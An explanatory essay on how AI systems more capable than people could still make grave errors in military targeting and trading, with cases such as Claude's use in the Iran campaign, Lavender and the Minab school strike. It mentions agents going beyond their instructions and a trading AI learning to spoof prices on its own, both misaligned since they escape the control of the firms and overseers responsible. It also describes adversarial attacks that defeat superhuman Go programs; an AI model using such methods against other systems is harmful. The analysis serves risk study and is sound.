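# Errors by AI more capable than humans in military and financial decisions

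## The concern, and where AI already takes part in these decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence and propose targets. Banks, funds and private investors use it to study markets and sometimes to trade. Some researchers, regulators and campaigners warn that AI systems more capable than people could make grave mistakes in both kinds of work, and cause damage before anyone had time to stop it. These mistakes could come from working from a wrong picture of the world, or from pursuing a badly specified goal with great skill, even without malice.

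Put that briefly, the warning is hard to assess, because it bundles together claims that rest on quite different evidence. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People will give AI more capable than themselves a large part in military and financial decisions.
2. That AI will still make some grave errors.
3. Testing and human review will miss some of them.
4. Some of the errors that slip through will do damage that nobody can undo.
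5. The safeguards now in place are too weak to prevent this.

Each claim depends on the earlier ones, so doubts compound. Someone who thinks each of the five is 80% likely, given those before it, should put the probability of the whole argument at about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Some of the claims are easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone would deny that a system making millions of decisions will get a few badly wrong, or that tired reviewers will approve some of those. There is far more room to disagree about how much authority people will hand over and whether the damage would be irreparable.

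The argument also doesn't compare AI's errors with people's. Human officers have bombed the wrong building and human traders have ruined their employers, so a reader could accept all five claims and still think AI an improvement on balance. The argument counts against using AI at all only if AI's errors would be more frequent than people's, larger, or likely to happen in many places at once.

### Errors, misuse and the meaning of "superhuman"

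An error here is any decision, whatever its cause, that the people responsible would reject if they knew all the relevant facts. Software can run without malfunctioning and still make errors if it has a misspecified objective, meaning a goal that differs from what its users want, either because someone wrote the goal down badly or because the system learned a different goal in training.

Misuse differs from error in that a person intends the harm and uses the AI to cause it. In markets, the two can be hard to tell apart. One example is spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it, in order to move the price. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, worries that a trading system could learn to manipulate prices on its own because manipulation is profitable, according to *The Financial World of AI*, an article from the Future of Life Institute,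 a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A trader who tells the system to spoof is misusing it. If nobody told it to spoof, and the firm would stop it on finding out, the spoofing is an error. It becomes misuse if the firm finds out and keeps quiet.

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at it. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, but only at chess. A general superhuman AI would outperform the best experts at nearly all mental tasks.

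The leading models of late 2026 fall somewhere in between. They are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on vast amounts of text, which answer questions and can plan and act through software. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, as often more capable than humans at hacking. These results don't show whether such a model can tell a barracks from a school in a satellite picture, or how it would trade in a panic. Skill has to be checked task by task, and people may give a system authority over one task because of its reputation at another.

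How much authority the system has matters as much as how good it is. A decision-support system analyses and recommends, while a person formally decides. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each one. A human in the loop is an arrangement between these two, in which the system acts only after a person approves each action.

Changing one setting in an app can be enough to let an AI act without human approval. In September, the US online brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced an AI system that trades on a customer's behalf. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off at any time. Doing so gives the system more authority without changing the model or the account.

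### Who has made the case

The financial version of the worry is older than LLMs. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started using new software, and within 45 minutes faulty orders had cost it $440 million, nearly four times its 2011 profit. The software was fast, but nowhere near superhuman in any general sense. In the years that followed, Wellman gave several reasons why autonomous trading agents are hard to control: they respond faster than any human can, firms can copy them in large numbers, they act independently, and they adapt to their surroundings. According to the Future of Life Institute, he saw work on such agents as practice, with lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along".

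Writers on military AI came to the question from the study of nuclear war. In a book chapter from the early 2020s, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke observed that researchers on global catastrophic risk had paid rather little attention to military AI. They asked whether it could contribute to a catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach that scale soon, because production limits and costs made them uncompetitive with the means of mass destruction that states already have. They were much more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, and described six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely, where escalation means any step that makes a conflict more violent or widens it.

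In that chapter, Maas and colleagues repeated the political scientist Michael Horowitz's judgement that most military uses of AI would be in logistics and training, not close to the battlefield. That caveat now looks weak, because by 2026 an LLM was helping to draw up target lists.

Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, makes the fullest recent case for concern about military AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the annual report of the Global Challenges Foundation (Garcia, 2026). She argues that militaries are already building AI into command, and that systems that learn from data behave unpredictably in situations their training did not cover. Their reasoning is opaque, which weakens oversight. Faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, which is most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. International principles are voluntary, and a state that ignores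 them faces no penalty. She adds that the more deeply militaries embed these systems in their institutions, the harder the systems become to remove. She also notes that supporters expect AI to lower casualties and make targeting more accurate.

Garcia's case rests largely on the defects of present systems, so it offers only limited support for the argument about superhuman ones. An AI that outperformed the best human analysts at identifying targets would have to cope with unfamiliar situations at least as well as they do. The claim that such an AI would still make grave errors needs separate support.

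This objection applies less to a warning from finance. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI agents in a June speech to a European Central Bank forum, published as *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). According to Seers, who covered the speech for Reuters, she said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify swings in a market already under stress. Even capable agents could together cause a crash this way, with each making a defensible choice. Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", and the Bank is considering new safeguards in response.

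### Military use in 2026

The clearest public evidence of AI in military decisions comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, during which a strike hit a school in Minab. Drawing on reporting by *The Washington Post*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officers reached the model through the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days by the Pentagon's count, and *Project Maven*, a book on the programme, credits the programme with a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day.

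A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people across the command work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. The 13,000 figure counts strikes, whether or not Claude proposed them. The accounts do establish that the model helped to produce and rank the list from which commanders worked. This is decision support, so the outcome depends on the quality of the human decision that follows. Garcia is concerned that commanders short of time will rely on the recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis.

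US policy is pushing the military to adopt more AI quickly. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January 2026, requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Anthropic tried to hold the department to limits on how it used Claude, and the two fell out. On 1 May, the department then raised the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June kept the deadline for adopting new models. It also made assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to do that work or direct any money to it.

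Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of the old barriers to military AI overdue, but they say the department has not matched the new vendors and deadlines with the staff and facilities to evaluate what it deploys. They think this will make adoption slower as well as riskier, since operators learn to avoid a tool whose failures nobody has mapped. The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Without more capacity, they expect use to stay confined to a handful of early-adopter offices. On the military side, then, the first of the five claims is well supported as a description of where policy is heading, but less so as a description of the whole force today.

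### Use in finance

Machines have long made decisions in finance. Automated algorithms already managed more than half of the trading volume in US shares when the Future of Life Institute published its article on Wellman. LLM agents are new, and they can take an instruction in ordinary English, read the news, and devise a strategy as well as carry it out.

The most widely quoted figure on AI agents, that 52% of finance firms use them, comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Seers states the finding somewhat more strongly than Cambridge Judge Business School, the centre's home institution. Seers describes the 52% as "already using" agentic AI, while the school describes them as "already experimenting" with it, which would include a firm that has only tried out an agent for sorting documents. The survey also covers financial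 services in general, not only trading, and according to the school's summary, the effects so far are gains in efficiency rather than new ways of doing business.

Breeden judged that, in trading, firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but she added that this could change quickly. Industry reports support this. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported in late November that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in a survey had generative AI in live use, but with little autonomy. At a conference covered in The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026), the head of investment execution at the asset manager Aberdeen said the firm has let some trades go through without a human trader since 2023, but that these are mainly low-value trades and trades for index-tracking funds.

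*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders think full autonomy is distant, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships in their business. They may be right, but their own jobs are at stake in the question. Some people who run trading desks are less sure. One executive in *AI could shrink trader roles* (Risk.net, June 2026) wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise. Large investors are also exploring what the CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes as networks of agents that continuously make and govern investment decisions. The same article warns that AI is least reliable when markets are most stressed.

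Amateur investors have been quicker than professionals to let AI agents trade for them. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. By late September, Robinhood said over 150,000 customers had one, or about half of one per cent of its roughly 29 million customers. Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that LLM agents on several other services also manage real money.

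Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote in *Fortune* that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood itself says that agents use its tools that often, which may include uses that only look up a price. For 150,000 customers, 30 million uses a day is about 200 each, which is plausible for look-ups but much less so for trades.

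The September product, which puts an agent inside the app for people with no technical knowledge, could raise all these numbers. Roberts reported that every customer would have access within the week, but the company promised it only "soon" and to eligible customers in the United States. Most customers will presumably start with a setting that requires them to approve each trade. The agents that customers have connected since May can place orders without the customer's input on each one. In the notice accompanying the May launch, Robinhood (2026) warned that strategies run by AI may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

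## Why a system more capable than people can still make grave errors

One objection to the whole warning is that a system more capable than people at choosing targets or trades makes fewer mistakes when choosing them, since that is most of what "more capable" means. On this view, each decision handed from a person to the system should lower the expected harm, so anyone who fears grave errors should want the change sooner.

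A more capable system can be less likely than people to make a grave error in any single decision and still make more grave errors in total, because people tend to use a fast and reliable system for more things. Suppose a team of people makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. On average, it makes 0.1 grave errors a year, or one a decade. The system that replaces the team gets only one in 100,000 badly wrong, but it makes 10 million decisions a year, so it averages 100 grave errors a year, a thousand times as many as the team.

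Those figures are invented, but the same sum works for real ones. At the start of the campaign against Iran, with targeting at more than double the pace of 2003, the share of wrongly chosen targets had to fall by more than half just to keep the daily number of wrong ones from rising. (A faster campaign may also be a shorter one, in which case the daily number is the wrong thing to count.)

The reply still holds where the number of decisions and their stakes do not grow. A pension fund that rebalances its holdings four times a year will get fewer errors if it gives the same job, with the same limits, to a better system. The reply also holds where people would have made all the extra decisions anyway. At one error in 10,000, people making 10 million decisions a year would get 1,000 of them badly wrong, so the system would prevent 900 grave errors a year. Even where people would not have made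 the extra decisions, those decisions may do enough good to outweigh the 100 that go wrong.

But volume and stakes probably will grow. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) observes that people entrust more capable AI with more general and more consequential tasks, and that failures become more severe as the tasks become broader. The arithmetic above also uses the same error rate for a quiet week and a war, and there are several reasons to doubt that the rate is constant.

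### Goals that leave something out

Suppose a fund trains a system to maximise the fund's profit after trading costs. The goal leaves out market stability, perhaps because the designers took it for granted or could not put a number on it. The fund holds $200 million of a $10 billion bond issue, and the system predicts that the bond will weaken. Selling the whole holding within an hour would push the price down by 3%. The fund would receive about 1.5% less than the opening price on average, which would cost it $3 million, and the other holders' bonds would lose $294 million in value. The system weighs the $3 million against the gain from selling early, but it does not count the $294 million because its goal includes only the fund's own profit.

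The price may recover within days, and whoever buys at the bottom gains what the sellers lose, so not all of that $294 million is damage. The harm comes if some of the other holders had borrowed against their bonds and now have to sell too.

A human trader at the same fund has much the same incentive, but also has a licence to lose, colleagues who would ask questions, and some idea of what a regulator would think of the trade. These concerns act as unwritten goals, and a system trained only on profit lacks them however skilled it is. Greater skill may even make things worse, since a system that predicts other traders' reactions more accurately will find more ways to profit from their forced sales.

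LLM agents are a partial exception. An LLM told to make money has learned from a great deal of writing about why market crashes are bad, so it may sensibly fill in what the instruction leaves out. But that knowledge may not reliably guide what an agent does. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents it had put to work went beyond their instructions.

### Conditions with few precedents

A century of daily share prices covers about 25,000 trading days, but very few were days of crisis, and these came in clusters, such as October 1929, October 1987, the autumn of 2008 and March 2020. So even a complete record contains only a handful of separate crashes, each with its own causes.

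Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the data, so rare events can have little influence on what it learns. Suppose a model is trained on 25,000 days of market data, 25 of which are crash days, and its errors start out equally large on every day. Doubling its error on the crash days would raise the average by only a tenth of one per cent. Training would still favour an adjustment that did this if it also reduced the error on ordinary days by slightly more than a tenth of one per cent. Engineers can give the crash days extra weight, but the model may then simply learn the peculiarities of those 25 days. They can also simulate crashes, but the model then learns what the engineers already believed about crashes.

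Wars are a worse source of data than markets. They provide fewer examples, the weapons change from one war to the next, and no two states have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons. Most of what an LLM learns about past wars was written afterwards by people who knew the outcome, whereas a commander has to act on contradictory reports about an enemy who is trying to stay hidden. AI also changes markets, so a price history from before trading agents arrived is a poor guide to a market full of them, especially if many of them make the same mistake at once.

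All of this applies to people too. Most officers have never fought a major war, and most traders under 35 were at school in 2008. The leading models can also solve some new problems, and have proved mathematical conjectures whose proofs were not in their training data. But people can check a proof before relying on it, while a commander who acts on a judgment of the enemy's intentions learns only afterwards, if ever, whether it was right. A superhuman system might outperform people by as much in a crisis as it does on an ordinary day, but its record on ordinary days is only weak evidence that it would.

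### Opponents who look for the weak spot

In war, and often in markets, an opponent benefits from the system's errors and will try to cause them. These still count as errors, even though the opponent intends the harm. The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It usually used the cyclic attack, in which it got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of its groups and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to defend the ring until it was too late. The attack also worked, unchanged, on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without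 a computer's help.

A person can explain to a novice how to defend against this attack, but Go AIs are harder to protect. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

KataGo's developers had introduced one of the three defences themselves. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that already contained a ring. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new KataGo, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used, and the attacker's win rate rose from zero to 92%. Another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo did about a thousand times as much search per move as it needs for superhuman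 play. A third attacker, which didn't use a ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing over and over, and won 91% of games at a lower search setting.

To test another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The attacker won less often when the defender searched more, so the training gave some protection.

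The remaining defence was to change the type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, and it also lost to the cyclic attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates this program as just short of superhuman. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fault lies in self-play, which is how these programs learn. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it is unlikely to discover them.

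Since those tests, KataGo has gained transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play significantly better for about the same computing time. But the earlier versions were also strong on average and still lost to the ring. Whether the new networks have the same weakness is an open question, because the tests were on versions from 2024 and earlier.

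In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory. We can learn little about the attack from his win. If the best human player needs two stones to have a chance, KataGo is still superhuman, as were the earlier versions that lost to the ring.

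It isn't clear how far this lesson applies to war and finance. Go should be an easy case for the defender, because there are few legal moves, KataGo is far stronger than any person, and it trains by playing against an opponent. But the attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and an enemy would rarely have such access to a military system. However, the attack also worked on programs it had not trained against, so practising on a similar system might be enough. In finance, anyone who sends orders to the same market as a trading system can learn something about how it reacts.

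### Different answers to the same question

KataGo's blind spot was at least consistent. Other errors come and go, so that a system gets a question right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure how much of AI models' error is of each sort, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. If a bond is worth 100, a system that always values it at 103 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A system that answers 97 half the time and 103 the other half also has a squared error of 9, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

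They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and looked at how the answers varied. The questions came from tests of science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and a set about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all now well behind the leading models.

The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the whole effect, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more scattered. This does not quite prove that long reasoning causes the scatter. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make several wrong answers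 plausible, while a short one can do so for only one or two.

The findings on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but rose somewhat on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

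*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence on size is mixed at best and tends to show incoherence falling as models grow. With Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The post also objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that is random, so a nearly perfect system can score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are random, while a broken one that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The criticism seems right on both points, but it does not affect the finding about length, which is relevant here because military planning and trading both involve long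 chains of steps.

Variance and bias need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. A staff officer who wants advice on the risk of nuclear escalation could ask 32 times and treat scattered answers as a warning. An agent that acts as it goes often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo actions such as selling bonds.

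Averaging also doesn't correct a misspecified objective, which can produce 32 identical wrong answers. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and the goal of its training, and the gap between that goal and what people wanted. They worry that the second gap will come to account for most of the error, because greater capability reduces the first gap and the variance but not the second gap. They could not test this because their tasks had well-defined right answers.

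### The price of searching more options

Even a system with the right goal, and with estimates that are correct on average, will tend to overrate the option it chooses. Every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the system has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The system's estimate for the option it chooses is at least as high as its estimate for the truly best option, or it would have chosen differently. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's, because nothing is better than the best. The system therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best option. Since its estimates are correct on average, the amount by which it overrates the best option averages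 zero, so the amount by which it overrates its choice must average zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. Suppose *n* options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*.

| Options compared (*n*) | Average overrating of the best-looking option |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* |
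| 1,000 | 3.2*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9*s* |

A fund might have its system test 1,000 trading strategies, none of which makes any money. If the estimates of annual return are typically off by two percentage points, the best-looking strategy will appear to earn more than 6% a year.

Options usually differ in value, and the effect shrinks as the differences grow, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one *s* apart, they originally put the overrating at 0.22*s*, then corrected it to 0.54*s* in 2007.

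In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, but the decision itself may be perfectly good. If a fund's AI must choose among 1,000 equally good strategies, picking the one with the luckiest estimate does no harm. The harm comes when the fund could also do nothing. If the AI wrongly predicts a 6% return, the fund may invest, and perhaps borrow to invest more, when it should have left its money where it was. A planning system that compares thousands of possible strikes with waiting has the same problem, because the strike that looks best will tend to be one whose risks the system has underestimated.

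A system more capable than people can search far more options, which increases the overrating, but its estimates should also be less noisy, which reduces it. The table suggests the second effect could easily be larger. Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles the overrating, so cutting the noise by a little more than half would more than offset the increase. Even with a million options, cutting the noise by 70% is enough. On these assumptions, the objection that more capable systems err less is still fairly strong.

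These assumptions favor the system, though, because very large errors almost never happen under a normal distribution. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains a blunder that makes it look superb, such as a school that the data list as a barracks. A staff that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan. A system that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one that compares 10,000 is almost certain to include at least one, which it will then rank at the top. Making the ordinary estimates more precise does not reduce this risk. Only making blunders rarer does, and to keep the risk from rising, their rate must fall as fast as the number of plans compared grows.

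The standard correction is to treat every estimate with some scepticism and pull it towards what was likely beforehand. Suppose that, before any analysis, options of this kind have an average value of *m*, and that their true values vary around *m* with standard deviation *t*. This is the prior. If the errors are normal as well, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (estimate − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

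The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected figure lies to *m*. The correction can therefore change which option looks best. Suppose *m* is 0 and *t* is 1, and one plan has an estimated value of 3 with a noise of 2, while another has an estimated value of 1.5 with a noise of 0.5. The correction cuts the first to 0.6 and the second to 1.2, so the second plan is the better choice. If the prior is right, the curse disappears, because each corrected figure is the best forecast of that option's true value given everything the system has observed, and choosing the highest figure does not change that.

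Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities would come from. In everyday trading, a fund can look up how thousands of earlier strategies turned out, and a capable system might well use that record to correct its estimates more consistently than people do. There is almost no such record for attacks on nuclear-armed states, so a prior for that decision would be largely guesswork, whether a person or a machine supplied it.

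## How errors arise when AI helps choose military targets

Information about a military target passes through several databases, programs and offices before anyone fires, and a mistake at any stage can go uncorrected. How often an army hits the wrong target therefore depends only partly on the AI's skill. Even an excellent system may recommend a strike based on what stood at a site ten years ago if the record it uses hasn't been updated since.

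### One target from start to finish

Suppose an armed group stores rockets in a warehouse in a port town. An army first notices the warehouse when a satellite photographs lorries outside and a listening station records a phone call about a delivery. Collection turns events on the ground into dated images, recordings and positions, which leave out a good deal. A camera can show a lorry but not its load, and a group that expects surveillance will move its rockets under cover.

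An analyst then enters the warehouse in a database, with its coordinates and a category such as "weapons store". The entry can easily become outdated. If the group leaves and a furniture dealer moves in, the database still lists the building as a weapons store until somebody corrects it. The main US target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

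To identify targets, software compares new images and intercepts with the examples it learned from, then attaches a label and a confidence score, such as "weapons store, 90%". The label may be based on a proxy. If most weapons stores in the training data received lorries at night, the software may give the same label to a bakery that does too. For people, the proxy is often a phone, which may be passed to someone else.

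The confidence score is the software's estimate of its own reliability, but it is easy to mistake for a measured success rate. In 2021, US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental targeting system that reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. He blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. An officer who took the 90% as fact would have expected 10% of the system's labels to be wrong, instead of about 75%.

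Ranking puts the identified targets in order of importance. A formula that counts rockets but not nearby civilians will rank a warehouse on a crowded street above one in the desert that holds slightly fewer. Ranking also tends to hide doubt, since a shaky identification gets a numbered place just like a solid one. Targets whose importance has been overestimated also tend to end up near the top of a long list, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

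The software then recommends what to strike and with which weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Maven Smart System helped with both in the campaign against Iran. Air Force Times adds that Claude, used within Maven, drafted a legal justification for each strike. Coordinates accurate to a metre can still mark the wrong building, and Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

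A commander approves or rejects the recommendation, often with a lawyer's advice. The commander usually sees a summary, not the photographs of lorries. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A reviewer who consults the same database entry as the software cannot discover that the entry is out of date. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes rejection even less likely.

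A missile flies to the coordinates it is given, so greater precision does not help if those coordinates are wrong. People may also enter the target building after the commander has approved the strike.

Damage assessment should catch targeting errors that everyone missed before the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's report for CNN, describes three stages of assessment in the US system. The first two check basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. An army that stops after the basic checks may record the destruction of the furniture dealer's stock as a success. The mistake then stays in the database, and anyone who later uses the strike to train or test the software will treat a wrong answer as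 correct.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Searching a whole population for combatants is especially prone to error, because nearly everyone in it is a civilian. Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants, with a classifier that correctly classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 combatants, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 people, or 9,990. Only about 9% of the 10,980 people it flags are combatants.

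The classifier still classifies 99 of every 100 people correctly. But most of the names on the list are civilians, because civilians outnumber combatants 999 to 1 and even a small error rate among them adds far more names than a high success rate among combatants. The table below shows how changing the classifier or the search affects the list.

| Search | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Combatants as a share of the list |
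|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 people, 99% accuracy | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The same people, 99.9% accuracy | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| The same people, 99.99% accuracy | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,000 people, 500 of them combatants, 99% accuracy | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 people, two independent checks with 99% accuracy, both of which must flag the person | 980 | 100 | 91% |

Most of the people an AI system lists as targets will be civilians unless the share of civilians it mistakes for combatants is lower, roughly, than the share of combatants in the population. A system could therefore outperform every human analyst and still list mostly civilians.

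A narrower search helps a great deal, but it needs good intelligence about where to look, and in this example it misses the 500 combatants outside the chosen group. A second check helps just as much if it is independent. If both checks rely on the same phone record, the second will repeat the first's mistakes and improve the list little.

An army might use the list only to decide whom to investigate, in which case a false positive wastes some of an analyst's time. The 9,990 civilians on the list are in danger when people under pressure treat every suspect as a target.

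### Friendly aircraft over Iraq, 2003

The same problem affected the US Patriot air-defence system long before LLMs. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, using its flight path as a proxy for what it was. The British inquiry found that the criteria were too broad, because engineers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to trust the system and had not focused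 on spotting false alarms.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of these eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. That was only about one loss per 20,000 sorties, though the rate was higher among flights that came near a Patriot battery, which many never did. The software was crude by today's standards. A better classifier would have helped, but friendly aircraft would still have far outnumbered enemy missiles.

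### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. Officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats the 20-second figure and quotes an expert who said Lavender made errors in 10% of cases.

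The 10% error rate applies to the people Lavender marked, not to all civilians in Gaza, since 10% of the territory's more than two million people would be over 200,000, far more than the system reportedly marked. According to the officers, the figure came from a manual check of a few hundred of the names. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to a militant group. Some of the remaining 90% might still have been unlawful targets, because a person can have a link to Hamas without being a combatant. The officers said the system had sometimes marked police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants.

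The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that such a system exists and combines information about suspected militants, but they disagree about what it produced and how officers used it. The officers described work they knew firsthand, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to examine the system or its records. Their account is strong enough to take seriously, but the 10% figure is too uncertain to use as a general measure of AI targeting.

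### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and the ground beside it. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. The research group Airwars also identified 157 victims by name, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

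As of late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry's findings, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They largely agree about the bad data. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target, and officers at US Central Command used that data to create the coordinates.

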